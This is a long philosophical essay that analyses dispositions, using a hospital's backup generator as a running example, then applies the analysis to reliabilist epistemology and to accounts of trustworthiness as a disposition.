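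Gabriele Contessa tries to define interference without mentioning the disposition it interferes with. He proposes, in part, that a disposition that depends on a thing's surroundings must make use of one of the thing's intrinsic dispositions, whereas a mimic does not. Friend and Kimpton-Nye reply that the styrofoam dish's own disposition to make a noise brings the Hater. The hidden motor similarly makes use of the alternator's disposition to produce current when something turns it.

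Kroll considers a version based on processes. When someone swallows a poison, a process begins that would kill him if nothing outside the process interfered. This version handles the antidote case, but Kroll finds a counterexample. In it, for two seconds, any hammer blow to the concrete block with an Achilles' heel would happen to land exactly on its weak spot with exactly the right force. During those two seconds the block would shatter without interference if someone struck it, yet it has not become disposed to shatter when struck.

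Kroll concludes that to have a disposition is to be in a state directed at the end that one does M in conditions C. On his view, we can speak of a process being interrupted because it has an end to reach. This is easy to accept for a generator, since someone built it to supply power. It is harder to accept that a wine glass is in a state directed at breaking, though Kroll thinks this directedness distinguishes fragility from a property like being triangular.

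### When it might not

All of these conditionals are about what a thing *would* do. Hájek thinks this is their main weakness, and he calls a disposition "minkish" if the thing has it but might not show it when the stimulus comes. This can happen in two ordinary ways. The response may be a matter of chance, as with his example of a glass that has a 90 per cent chance of breaking. Or the stimulus may cover various cases, some of which would not produce the response, as when a blow lands on a fragile glass's one strong spot.

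Hájek argues that such cases refute Lewis's analysis as well as the simple one. Suppose a backup generator in good condition has a 2 per cent chance of failing to start, whatever anyone does. If the mains failed, the generator might not start, and then nothing would have caused it to supply power. It therefore has no property that *would* join with the mains failure to cause it to supply power. So on Lewis's analysis, the generator is not disposed to supply power when the mains fails, even though it starts 98 times in 100.

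Adding "probably" does not solve the problem. Suppose a generator is certain to start above freezing and certain not to start below it. We can't say that it would have a high chance of starting if the mains failed, because the mains might fail on a night below freezing, when it would have no chance. The analysis may also be circular, because some philosophers think that this kind of chance is itself a disposition that comes in degrees.

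Having a disposition also doesn't require the behavior to have any particular probability. Hájek suggests that we might correctly call rattlesnakes disposed to attack when provoked even if they attack less than half the time, because we are comparing them with more docile snakes. And a fair coin tossed infinitely often might land heads every time, although the chance of that is zero. He thinks it is more natural to say that things have dispositions to varying degrees, and that we call something "disposed" once the degree is high enough.

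### Habits

Some sentences, which linguists call habituals, can be true despite exceptions. "Ann keeps secrets" can be true even though she revealed one after a dentist appointment. Fara uses habituals to explain dispositions. As Friend and Kimpton-Nye present his view, a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it Ms when C in virtue of its intrinsic properties.

This suits the snowed-in generator well, since one snowy night does not falsify "it supplies power when the mains fails". The surge is a harder case because it would burn out the starter in every power cut, and a machine that fails every time hardly supplies power when the mains fails. The words "in virtue of its intrinsic properties" are supposed to exclude mimics, but they may not. Suppose that whenever the mains fails, the contractor's engineers start the generators with green casings by hand. Those generators supply power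 in mains failures because of an intrinsic property, their colour, even if their control units are dead. Friend and Kimpton-Nye use a similar example about mugs whose printed pattern leads to their destruction.

A further difficulty concerns things that nobody has tested. Ryan Wasserman finds it wrong to say that a bell rings when struck if nobody ever strikes it, though it may well be disposed to ring. Not everyone will share this intuition, particularly about machines, since a salesman can say that a generator still in its crate starts when the mains fails. E. J. Lowe proposed to explain such a claim by the kind of thing it describes, as in "bells ring when struck". But members of a kind differ, so generators of a given model may start when the mains fails even though one hospital's generator has a seized pump and would not.

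Someone who adopted Fara's view would look for a pattern and then ask what explains it. Ann's friend could forgive one lapse, but he would want to know whether she usually stays silent out of loyalty or because her sister talks over her.

### A proportion of cases

Manley and Wasserman replace the single conditional with many. They propose that a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is a scenario in which C obtains and everything that could affect whether the thing Ms is specified. For the generator, each C-case is a mains failure with a definite temperature, fuel level, state of the air grille and so on. One generator is more disposed to supply power than another if it would do so in a larger proportion of these cases.

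Theories that consider many possible cases do not need to exclude interferers, because the situation on any one night is only one case among many. Snow may keep a working generator from starting in some cases, but the generator starts in most of the others. In some cases, a technician asleep next door or a motor behind the wall may make up for a broken generator, but in most cases it has no such help and fails.

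A generator can have the disposition to supply power in an outage to a high degree and still be unreliable where it is installed. Suppose we have chosen 1,000 outage scenarios so that each deserves equal weight, and the hospital's generator supplies power in 970 of them, so it has the disposition to a high degree. The hospital installs it in a basement where the storms that bring down the power lines also blow wet leaves against the air grille, blocking it completely in 8 outages out of 10. The generator's reliability in that setting is at most 2 in 10. It could be lower, because the battery might fail on a night when the grille is clear.

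The two figures are compatible because few of the 1,000 scenarios take place in a basement like this one. Say that 10 do, and that the generator starts in 2 of them. It then starts in 968 of the other 990, which makes 970 in all. The engineers are not mistaken if they call it an excellent generator, and neither is the surgeon who refuses to operate.

If the hospital replaced the generator with a model that started in 990 scenarios out of 1,000, reliability in the basement would still be at most 2 in 10, because the leaves would stop the new engine too. A better grille would improve reliability far more, without changing the degree of the disposition. With a mimic, reliability can be high even though the disposition is weak. If a hidden motor supplies power in 9 outages out of 10, the dead generator in front of it has a reliability of 9 in 10 in that building but hardly any disposition to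 supply power.

Someone who wants to know how the generator will perform tonight should ask about its setting. Inspecting the basement on a calm day would give a misleading picture of that setting, because the leaves come with the storms. Someone choosing a generator for a hospital still being planned should ask about the wider range of cases.

### Weighting and counting the cases

The figure of 970 depends on the choice of scenarios. If basements like this one made up half the total weight, the same generator, unchanged, would have the disposition to a degree of about 59 per cent instead of 97. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that the weights are supposed to depend on several things, including how close a case is to actuality and the context in which someone is speaking, which makes the proportions extremely hard to interpret. Kroll, following Troy Cross, asks whether weighting is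 any improvement on appealing to normal conditions. If we give blocked grilles a low weight because we don't think a generator should be judged by them, we are still relying on a judgement about which conditions are normal, but expressing it as a number.

Counting cases is also a problem, because temperature alone could take infinitely many values. The set of cases in which the generator starts may then be the same size, in the mathematical sense, as the set of all cases, so counting gives no useful proportion. We need a way to measure sets of cases, and there is more than one. Suppose a generator fails below freezing. If we spread the cases evenly between −20 and 40 °C, it fails in a third of them. If we weight each temperature by how often it occurs in Lisbon, it hardly ever fails. Manley and Wasserman make some suggestions about measurement, but critics still consider it a serious difficulty.

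Manley and Wasserman weight possible outcomes by their chances, because counting possible worlds may not give the right chances. If an electron has one chance in three of curving upwards in a magnetic field, there is no reason to expect exactly twice as many possible worlds in which it does not. Weighting by chance would let them describe the generator with a 2 per cent chance of failing without claiming to know what it would do tonight.

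Two counterexamples concern things that people protect because they are delicate. Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* describes a computer processor that is disposed to overheat when it runs many demanding tasks. Anyone who could build such a processor would know this and fit a heatsink and fans, so the processor stays cool in nearly all the possible cases in which it works hard. Kroll thinks it is still disposed to overheat, which is why it has the fans. Friend and Kimpton-Nye imagine a law that requires every Ming vase to sit in a protective case. The vases might then break less often than kitchen tumblers, even though they are more fragile.

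One can reply by including more cases in which there is no such law, or in which someone forgot the fans. This may work for the vases, though it requires another decision about weights. It does not help with malleability. Any pressure deforms a piece of metal at least slightly, so we cannot use the proportion of cases in which it deforms to show that one piece is twice as malleable as another. For the same reason, the figure of 970 in 1,000 does not measure how many wards the generator can power.

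### What a thing can easily do

Barbara Vetter defines dispositions without reference to a stimulus. On her view, a thing is disposed to M if it *can* M to a sufficiently high degree. Something is fragile if it can easily break, whether or not we can say what would break it. As a rough guide, she measures the degree by the proportion of relevant possible situations in which the thing Ms.

Friend and Kimpton-Nye set out one of her reasons. Some fragile glasses break at a light tap, while others need a firm knock. If the stimulus for fragility is any blow from a tap upwards, the glasses that need a firm knock are not fragile, because they survive taps. If the stimulus is a firm knock, a glass that breaks at a tap is not showing its fragility. No single stimulus seems right for both kinds of glass, but both can easily break. The view also fits talkativeness, since talkative people need no particular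 stimulus to talk.

It has the same problems with counting as Manley and Wasserman's proposal, and one of its own. Nathan Wildman compares a venomous snake with a less venomous robotic one that humans have to build. The natural snake exists in many possible situations where there are no humans to bite, while the robot exists only where there are humans. The robot may therefore harm humans in a higher proportion of the situations in which it exists, even though it is less venomous. Vetter has replied to this objection.

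The hospital also has a practical reason to put the stimulus back into the account. A generator that runs only while the mains is working can easily supply power but is useless in a power cut. Vetter could include the condition in the manifestation, as she does with electric charge, whose manifestation is a whole relation between distance and force. The manager could then ask how easily the generator can meet the requirement "power whenever the mains fails". With Ann, the opposite disposition is perhaps more useful. Her friend wants to know how easily she could let the secret out, and he can ask that without listing every question that might lead her to do it.

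### Causal models

Friend and Kimpton-Nye describe dispositions with structural equations, which scientists use to represent what causes what. In the equation P ⇐ G × F, for example, the value of P depends on the values of G and F, and would change if they did. Suppose F is 1 if the mains fails, G is 1 if the generator has the disposition, and P is 1 if the generator delivers power, and each is otherwise 0. Their models of a poison, a wire and a styrofoam dish can then be applied to the hospital.

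| Situation | Equations |
|---|---|
| Sound generator, no interferer | P ⇐ G × F |
| Snow (S = 1 if it blocks the grille) | P ⇐ G × F × (1 − S) |
| Surge that burns out the starter | G ⇐ 1 − F, and P ⇐ G × F |
| Technician who repairs the pump | G ⇐ F, and P ⇐ G × F |
| Hidden motor (H = 1 if it is there) | P ⇐ (G + H − G × H) × F |

When the mains fails, P is 0 in both the snow case and the surge case, but G changes only in the surge case. The porter can fix the snow case by changing S, while an engineer has to cut the link between F and G to fix the surge case. A manager could work out what to repair from the equations, but not from a proportion.

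These equations treat the disposition as one of the causes, so they do not explain what it is to have a disposition. Friend and Kimpton-Nye propose that a thing has a disposition to degree d if and only if its manifestation depends on the stimulus according to the function that d determines. Suppose a generator can deliver up to 200 kilowatts. During a power cut, its output equals the demand up to 200 kilowatts and stays at 200 beyond that. This function contains a conditional for every level of demand. A generator that levels off at 100 kilowatts is half as powerful in a clear sense.

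The function also covers what happens without the stimulus. Contessa points out that a mug of hot coffee would cool if someone said "Abracadabra" over it, but only because it is cooling anyway. Similarly, a generator that is stuck on would supply power if the mains failed. The simple conditional analysis counts such a generator as disposed to supply power when the mains fails, but the causal-model analysis does not, because the generator would be running even if the mains had not failed.

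Friend and Kimpton-Nye admit that this simple version cannot be quite right. A mask breaks the link between stimulus and manifestation, and so does a second cause that would have produced the manifestation anyway. They treat the simple version as a starting point and outline amendments. Even on that version, a trusting person should vary the demand and see how the output changes, instead of only checking whether the lights came on.

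### Degrees and bases

The proportion theory, Vetter's view and the causal-model analysis all allow dispositions to come in degrees. Lewis's and Schlosser's formulas, normal-conditions clauses and Fara's habituals do not, unless someone adds a scale to them. Lewis, Schlosser and Fara each require an intrinsic property that accounts for the behaviour, and an engineer could look for that property in a generator. The theories that allow degrees do not require anyone to identify such a property. The engineer might find a worn battery and expect the generator to fail more often, but to estimate the figure of 970 she has to work out how the parts would behave in a great many power cuts, most of which will never happen.

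## Reliability as a track record and as a disposition

The hospital wants power from its generator, but it wants true beliefs from a thermometer or a weather forecast, such as the belief that tonight will be below freezing. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, call a source of beliefs reliable if it mostly produces true ones. They disagree about whether this standard applies to the beliefs the source actually produces or to those it would produce in a wider range of cases. Many of their test cases involve hidden helpers and demons who interfere with beliefs, much as the snow and the hidden motor interfere with the generator.

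### Process reliabilism

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view now known as process reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he wanted to explain justification without related notions such as reasonableness, using instead truth, causation and purely psychological notions such as belief and memory.

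On this theory, whether a belief is justified depends on how it was formed. Suppose the hospital porter believes that today is Tuesday and that the fuel lorry comes on Tuesdays. It follows that the lorry will come today, and he believes that too, but only because he is looking forward to seeing the driver. He has good premises for this belief, but it is not justified, because they played no part in how he formed it. He formed it by wishful thinking, which often produces false beliefs, as do guessing and hasty generalisation. Perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly produce true ones.

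Reasoning needs a slightly different test, because even perfect logic can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman calls a way of reasoning conditionally reliable if enough of its conclusions are true when its premises are. He leaves the required proportion of true beliefs vague, though it is presumably well over half.

Goldman also left open whether the proportion is the actual long-run frequency of true beliefs or a propensity, which also takes in what would happen in merely possible uses of the process. He thought that our ordinary idea of justification was vague on this point. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, replied that he could not see how anyone could take a tendency to be an actual frequency.

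### Why actual frequency is not enough

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes someone who works out 12 × 13 on a calculator without realising that it is broken and produces answers at random. It happens to display 156, which is correct. If nobody uses that calculator again, it will have a perfect track record even though it was never reliable.

A source of beliefs can be reliable without ever having succeeded, like a generator that has never been through a power cut. Madison (2021), in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, imagines a patient whose operation gives her a perfect ability to add, but who dies of complications before adding anything. She had a reliable ability for a short time, because she would have got any sum right. Even a complete record may not show whether a source is reliable. Alston's example is an atlas that nobody ever opens, which may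 be accurate even though its complete record is empty. Alston agrees that counting successes is the most direct way to find out whether something is reliable.

Someone who equates reliability with actual frequency also has to say which period counts. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, points out that storm forecasting has improved with technology and may get worse if the climate becomes more erratic. If we count every forecast up to now, old mistakes lower the reliability of tonight's forecast. If we count future forecasts too, its reliability depends partly on storms in the distant future.

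Frise adds that a single belief could make too much difference. Suppose a process needs to have produced more true beliefs than false ones to be reliable, and so far it has produced 500 of each. If its next belief is true, the process becomes reliable, and on the simplest version of the theory all its beliefs become justified, including the new one. The new belief would then be justified partly because it happened to be true, which is the sort of luck that justification was supposed to exclude.

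### Alston's typical situations

Alston treats reliability as a disposition, like the elasticity of a rubber band that nobody ever stretches. A belief-forming process is reliable if it would produce a high proportion of true beliefs in a suitable range of cases. The range must include enough cases, and they must vary in relevant ways. An arithmetic test of only easy sums would show little about someone's ability.

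The range must also have limits. Any way of perceiving will fail in some possible situations, and we could create some of them ourselves with realistic dummies or holograms. Alston therefore considers only situations "of the sort we typically encounter". A thermometer can be reliable even though it would not work on the sun. His view resembles the proportion theory of dispositions, restricted to typical cases, and "typical" raises the same questions as "normal" did. He accepts that the boundary between typical and atypical cases is imprecise and may move as technology and culture change, and he thinks the concept should be about that loose.

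### Sosa's competences

Ernest Sosa explains knowledge by comparing a believer with an archer. For Sosa, a competence is a disposition to succeed at something one aims at or values. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, illustrates the role of the aim with sugar, which is disposed to dissolve in water but has no competence to dissolve because it isn't trying to.

A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it comes from a reliable skill, and apt if it hits the target *because* of that skill. If a friend sees a skilled archer's arrow going wide and moves the target into its path, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa evaluates beliefs in the same way, with truth as the target, so a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. J. Adam Carter has since extended this approach to trust.

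Gómez Alonso (2021) describes the three parts of a complete competence in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*. The seat is the innermost skill, the shape is the agent's overall inner condition at the time, and the situation is the surroundings. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), Sosa counts distance and light as part of an archer's situation, and being tired or alert as part of her shape.

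Sosa's scheme is useful for describing interferers, although he did not design it for that. Fog over the archery range does not affect the archer's skill, just as the snow did not affect the generator's engine. One philosopher might say that she is still disposed to hit the target but the fog masks the disposition, while another might say that she is not disposed to hit it in fog. Sosa can agree with both, because she has kept the seat of her competence but lost the complete competence. When Ann talked after the dentist, the problem was what Sosa calls her shape.

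It is less clear whether a competence is an intrinsic property. A perfect duplicate of the archer would share her seat and shape, but if the duplicate were standing in fog, she would be in a different situation and so would lack the complete competence. Gómez Alonso nevertheless argues that competences can depend on context and still be intrinsic.

### Temp and the hidden helper

Pritchard's best-known case is a man called Temp, who uses a thermometer to find out the temperature of a room. The thermometer is broken, and its reading fluctuates randomly within a certain range. But a helper hidden in the room controls the heating and, whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, makes the room's temperature match the reading. Temp has no reason to suspect anything, and his beliefs about the temperature are always true.

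Pritchard thinks that Temp does not know the temperature, but that luck is not the reason. The man with the calculator was lucky because the same calculator could easily have displayed a wrong answer, whereas Temp's belief could not easily have been false, since the helper is there every time. Looking at similar possible occasions as well as actual ones does not expose the problem, because Temp would be right on those too.

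According to Pritchard, the match between Temp's beliefs and the facts has the wrong "direction of fit". Suppose Temp opens a window in January. A working thermometer would fall as the room cooled, but Temp's keeps fluctuating, and the helper has to heat the room back up to whatever it shows when Temp next looks. Temp's beliefs are true because the helper adjusts the room to match the thermometer, whereas the reading should depend on the room's temperature.

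The helper is a mimic in the sense used for the generator, because he makes a broken thermometer seem disposed to show the temperature. Pritchard doesn't use the word "mimic", although he does regard cognitive abilities as dispositions. Temp's ability to read a thermometer is sound and would give him knowledge if someone replaced the instrument, but it doesn't explain why he is right.

Mimicry may not be the whole explanation. Suppose instead that the helper has an accurate thermometer and keeps moving the needle on Temp's to match it. The helper is still a mimic, because Temp's thermometer cannot measure anything by itself. But the needle now follows the room's temperature, so it is much more tempting to say that Temp knows the temperature, with some help he is unaware of. If so, whether the reading is made to fit the temperature or the reverse matters more to knowledge than whether the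 thermometer itself has the disposition to measure temperature.

One could insist that Temp knows the temperature in the original case too, since he never dresses too warmly and would do no better with a new thermometer. Pritchard considers this response desperate, because it means giving up or weakening the idea that knowledge must come from the knower's ability. The argument is more convincing as a point about reliance, because someone who knew that the helper never left could reasonably rely on Temp's reports, just as the hospital manager could rely on a broken generator with a technician in the next room.

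Pritchard also discusses Alvin Plantinga's case of a man whose brain lesion causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. The process cannot go wrong, but the man's belief is not knowledge. *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions* presents the lesion as a challenge to reliabilism, because the belief does not seem justified even though the process is reliable. The lesion is hard to call a mimic, since it has a real tendency to produce a true belief. Pritchard answers that a cognitive ability must be both reliable and suitably integrated with a person's other ways of forming beliefs, and the lesion is not integrated in this way.

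### The benevolent demon

In a passage that Frise quotes, Goldman imagines a helper on a much larger scale, a benevolent demon who has been lazy until now but will soon start "arranging things so that our wishes come true". In the long run, most beliefs formed by wishful thinking will then be true. If reliability is actual long-run frequency, wishful thinking is reliable, and the porter's belief about the lorry may be justified. It may be justified even before the demon acts, since Goldman leaves unclear when future successes begin to count.

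The demon also looks like a mimic, though Goldman does not make this comparison. The demon doesn't change how the porter forms beliefs. He sends the lorry because the porter hoped for it, so the facts are made to match the belief, as they are in Temp's case.

Goldman considered excluding such cases by counting only how a process performs in environments that nobody has manipulated. Graham objects that this excludes too much. If a benevolent God designed the world so that human perception works, perception is reliable because of manipulation, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody has ever known anything by looking. People also manipulate their surroundings whenever they turn on a light, and they are still justified in believing what they then see.

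Direction of fit distinguishes these cases better than manipulation does. When the light is on, the porter's belief about the car park still depends on what is in it, but when the demon is at work, what is in the car park depends on what the porter would like to believe. Some ordinary beliefs are also of the second kind. A nurse may know that she will be home by six because she has decided to be, but she makes the belief true herself by leaving on time, whereas the porter has no control over the lorry and doesn't know about the demon.

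The best argument that the porter's belief is justified is that the demon might be permanent. Children who had always seen wishes come true would learn to rely on wishing as we rely on our eyes. Alston allows the range of typical situations to change, so he might have to accept that wishful thinking could become reliable. Graham discusses a related example of aliens who detect their surroundings by clairvoyance waves, much as we do by light. Their beliefs do seem justified, even though clairvoyance does not work in our world. But the aliens get information about their surroundings from the waves, and the porter gets no such information from the demon.

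### The deceived twin

In the cases so far, people are right without the ability one would expect. Stewart Cohen, with Keith Lehrer in 1983 and alone in 1984, described people who seem to do everything properly but are nearly always wrong. Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem.

In Graham's version, Norma is walking round a park, and her eyes give her true beliefs about the trees. Vicki is her exact psychological duplicate, but she is floating in a vat in another possible world, where a computer gives her the same experiences. She falsely believes there is a tree in front of her. Most people who consider the case feel that if Norma's beliefs are justified, so are Vicki's, since Vicki responds to her experiences exactly as Norma does. But Vicki's perception hardly ever produces a true belief. If it is therefore unreliable, a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable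 process, and Goldman's theory is false.

Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, denies that the demon's deception makes Vicki's perception unreliable. He argues that reliability is a disposition, so a process can be reliable without ever showing it. He borrows Lewis's sorcerer example and adds Lily, a truthful person who always intends to tell the truth but always lies because a villain controls her mind. According to Baysan, she is still reliable because she would tell the truth if the villain left her alone. In the same way, a demon can stop a reliable process from producing true beliefs without making it unreliable.

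Madison calls this masking when he describes the view, though Baysan does not. The term fits Vicki's case better than the sorcerer's. The sorcerer is a reverse-cycle fink because he changes the glass at the moment someone strikes it. The computer gives Vicki false material without changing how she forms beliefs.

Madison thinks that Vicki has no reliable process for the computer to mask. He first makes the demon stronger, so that it deceives Vicki's counterparts in every possible world in which they use their faculties. He compares this to a vase that God has promised to protect forever. If the vase cannot break in any possible situation, Madison says, it is no longer fragile, rather than fragile but "super-masked". Likewise, a process that cannot produce true beliefs is unreliable, rather than reliable but always thwarted.

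Baysan could reply that his demon, like his villain, interferes only contingently. It is also unclear what counts as the process. If Norma and Vicki form beliefs in the same way, then that way produces true beliefs in at least one possible situation, Norma's walk in the park. Madison has to exclude Norma by considering only Vicki and the people in her predicament.

His other argument does not need such a powerful demon. Even if the vase stays fragile, he says, that is because fragility depends on its microstructure, which packing doesn't change. But whether a process produces true beliefs depends partly on the environment, so exact duplicates can differ in reliability. This is a problem for the comparison with packed glasses, though a smaller one if reliability concerns a range of situations that is the same for both women. Vicki would be right about the trees as soon as someone gave her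 Norma's surroundings, without any training. That is the best reason to say that she has a competence and that the computer is masking it.

The best reason to deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified is that justification is supposed to lead to truth. Graham calls reliabilists "heroic" if they accept that her beliefs are unjustified. They usually add that she is rational to hold them, and that people confuse being rational with being justified. Someone who relied on her beliefs to find a real tree would never find one, however rational Vicki was.

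Sosa calls Vicki's beliefs adroit, because the competence they come from is reliable in *our* world, but not apt, because they are not true. Graham objects to the phrase "our world". With that phrase, clairvoyant aliens speak truly when they call their own beliefs justified, because clairvoyance is reliable where they are, but we speak falsely when we call the same beliefs justified, because it is not reliable here. Graham thinks that we and the aliens should be able to agree. He prefers to ask how a process performs in the normal conditions for its use, which for perception do not include being in a vat.

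### The generality problem

The process that produces a belief fits many descriptions. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, press reliabilists to say which type of process they mean. In one of their examples, Smith sees a maple tree outside his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is one near his house. The process behind his belief is perception, but it is also vision, and recognising a maple in sunlight. These types may not be equally reliable, so we do not know whether Smith's belief is justified until we know which type matters.

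Suppose a porter checks a generator's fuel by looking at a gauge. Of 1,000 representative readings, 900 are in mild weather, and 891 of those are correct. The other 100 are in frost, when ice holds the needle still, and only 20 of those are correct. One frosty morning, the porter looks at the gauge and believes the tank is full.

| Description of what he did | Proportion of true beliefs |
|---|---|
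| Read the gauge | 911 in 1,000, or about 91 per cent |
| Read the gauge in frost | 20 in 100, or 20 per cent |
| Read the gauge at 7.10 this morning | 1 in 1 if the tank is full, otherwise 0 in 1 |

Richard Feldman pointed out that the theory gives unacceptable results if the process behind a belief is described too narrowly or too broadly. If the description fits only one occasion and we count actual results, every true belief is justified and every false one is unjustified. If the description is as broad as "made an inference", beliefs reached by careful and foolish inferences are equally justified.

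Someone describing a disposition faces the same choice when specifying the stimulus condition. The stimulus for a fuel gauge could be someone looking at it, or someone looking at it in frost. With the broad stimulus, the gauge is good but ice sometimes masks its disposition, while with the narrow one, the gauge is bad in frost and nothing is masked. Feldman's description that fits only one occasion resembles the very precisely specified fall that breaks a sturdy block of concrete. In both cases, the result depends on the details of one occasion, so it is little evidence of what the thing is like in general.

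Alston's solution is to define the relevant type by a habit in the believer's mind. When the porter looks at the gauge, his habit takes the needle's position as input and produces a belief about the fuel. The type consists of all the beliefs that this habit would form. Neither the frost nor the fact that it is Wednesday is part of the type, because the habit takes no account of them.

This is a principled way to choose a type, but it doesn't settle how reliable the type is. Although Alston removed the frost from the description of the process, we still have to decide how many frosty mornings to include among the typical situations, which is the same weighting problem the proportion theory has. Jack Lyons, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, instead includes the lighting and the person's distribution of attention in the type itself, which makes the types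 very narrow.

Goldman later argued that people manage without a full answer. He describes Geraldine, who sinks over 80 per cent of her shots at her local gym. Her friend Henry cannot say exactly how she aims or holds the ball, but he can see that she has some fairly reliable technique. That seems right, but if Henry wants to bet on her in a windy playground, he has to decide whether the shots in the gym are the relevant ones, and he cannot settle that from the 80 per cent figure.

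Frise suggests in a note that the generality problem and his own problem about time are both versions of the reference class problem, that of choosing the group of cases from which to take a probability. None of these authors equates the generality problem with choosing a stimulus condition, though Alston comes close when he compares a reliable process with a rubber band. The two choices differ in that a stimulus condition concerns only when something should happen, while a type of process also concerns which thing has the disposition, such as the porter's habit or the gauge on the wall.

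### What a disposition adds to a success rate

Suppose three nurses each misread 8 thermometers out of 100. One never learned to read the scale properly, one is exhausted after a double shift, and one works under a dim lamp. In Sosa's terms, the fault lies in the first nurse's seat, the second's shape and the third's situation, so the first needs training, the second sleep and the third a brighter lamp. Someone who knew only that each nurse was right 92 per cent of the time could not tell which of them to trust in good light after a day off.

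Much of the practical value of treating reliability as a disposition is that it lets us call a new instrument reliable before anyone has used it, and gives us a reason to expect Temp's thermometer to fail when the helper goes home. But it does not tell us how tired a nurse can be before we should stop calling her reliable. Frise argues that it does not solve his problem about time either, because each possible situation we count has its own past and future, and we still have to say which part matters. For a patient with a fever at four in the morning, the relevant cases are probably those in which the nurse is at the end of a double shift.

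## Trustworthiness as a disposition

A nurse who still reads thermometers correctly at the end of a double shift is reliable when her patient needs her to be, and she would be just as reliable if she disliked him. Philosophers disagree about whether she would then also be trustworthy. Most think trustworthiness is a disposition, but they differ over what a trustworthy person is disposed to do, for whom, and why. Shemmer (2024) notes in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People* that it is still an open question whether trustworthiness requires a particular motive or only a reliable intention to keep one's obligations or commitments.

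### Good will and being counted on

Baier's view of trust implies a demanding view of trustworthiness. If Ann's friend trusts her by relying on her good will, she deserves his trust only if she is disposed to look after what he has entrusted to her because she cares about him. It isn't enough that she never gossips. Baier excludes people we can count on only because of their habits, or because of fear, anger or any other motive they could have while wishing us ill.

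Karen Jones once defended a version of this view. But in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of her 2012 article, she finds good will hard to define. If it means friendly feelings, it excludes a conscientious doctor who dislikes her patient. If it also covers honesty, integrity and conscientiousness, it means little more than having some good motive. She concludes that the good motives are alike in that each can lead a person to treat "he's counting on me" as a reason.

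By her definition, B is trustworthy with respect to A in domain D if and only if B is competent in D and, if A were counting on her in D, she would take that as a compelling reason to do what he was counting on her to do. Other reasons can outweigh a compelling reason, but not easily. A counts on B when he builds into his plans an expectation about her that would leave him worse off if it proved false. Because trustworthiness in this sense is relative to a person and a domain, Ann may be trustworthy toward her friend about secrets but not about money, and not trustworthy toward her brother-in-law about anything.

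A trustworthy person also has to notice when someone is counting on her, and for what. Someone who seldom notices this will let people down without meaning to, and someone who thinks everyone is counting on her will meddle.

Fear fails Jones's test. If Ann were afraid of her friend, she would pay close attention to what he expected, but only to predict what he would punish. If she learned that he could not punish her this time, his expectations would stop influencing her, even though she was still afraid of him in general.

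Jones makes a similar objection to Russell Hardin, who thinks that a trustworthy person has an interest of her own in serving the truster's interests, usually because she wants the relationship to continue. Hardin takes an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an army officer and a merchant, Trifonov, both profit from lending out army funds. Trifonov treats the officer just as a trustworthy partner would until the officer's posting ends, when he keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

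### Virtue, commitments and obligations

Nancy Potter regards trustworthiness as a virtue of character. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) summarises her view as requiring a disposition to respond to trust in appropriate ways, given one's relationship to the truster and other virtues such as justice and compassion. On this view, trustworthy people have this disposition towards anyone who entrusts something to them, and they have it because of their character.

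Jones denies that trustworthiness is a virtue, and her main example is a spy inside a genocidal army. Honesty cannot require the spy to lie, even when justice does. But trustworthiness can require her to let people down, because she can only do what the liberation army is counting on her to do by failing the officers who also count on her. Potter could reply that frustrating the officers' trust is an appropriate response to it. That reply seems right about the spy, but it means that nobody can tell whether a person is trustworthy without first deciding what justice requires of her.

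Hawley defines trustworthiness as a disposition to avoid unfulfilled commitments, and she requires no special motive. Someone who makes very few commitments can therefore be fully trustworthy. Simion and Kelp find this implausible. They think a self-driving car that never commits to taking anyone anywhere would be less trustworthy than one that makes such commitments and sometimes fails to keep them. A friend who answers every request with "I can't promise" seems a similar case. But Hawley holds that roles and relationships can commit people to making further commitments, so this friend may already be breaking a commitment.

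Kelp and Simion define trustworthiness in terms of obligations rather than commitments. For them, being trustworthy to do something means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations to do it, whatever the motive and whether or not the obligations were taken on voluntarily. The obligations need not be moral. In *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023) allow that a professional thief could be maximally trustworthy at fulfilling contracts to procure illicit goods.

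Jones objects to accounts that accept any motive, in particular Diego Gambetta's, which says that a trustworthy person is roughly one who is likely enough to do what benefits us, or at least doesn't harm us. She argues that if fear, vanity, habit and kindness all qualify, then trustworthy people share nothing that would explain their behaviour or help us encourage it. Kelp and Simion can answer that trustworthy people all do what they ought to do. But a school that wanted to make its pupils trustworthy would still have to decide whether to appeal to their sympathy or their fear.

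### Degrees and thresholds

In *What is trustworthiness?* (2023), Kelp and Simion analyse both being trustworthy in general and being trustworthy in a particular matter, such as keeping your secrets. They start with the second. They hold that a person is *maximally* trustworthy to do something if and only if she has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil her obligations to do it. The closer she comes to that maximum, the more trustworthy she is to do it.

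Simion and Willard-Kyle measure the strength of the disposition by the probability that it will manifest, given the obligation and suitable conditions. In their example, George generally washes the dishes when he should, but may fail to during the Eurovision final or when he has nearly finished a book. A second person may fail only during the final, so she is more trustworthy than George about dishes. Suppose each has to wash up every evening for a year, the final takes up one evening, and George is near the end of a book on ten others. If George skips the dishes on all eleven evenings and the second person skips them only on the night of the final, he washes up on 354 evenings out of 365 (about 97 per cent) and she washes up on 364 (about 99.7 per cent).

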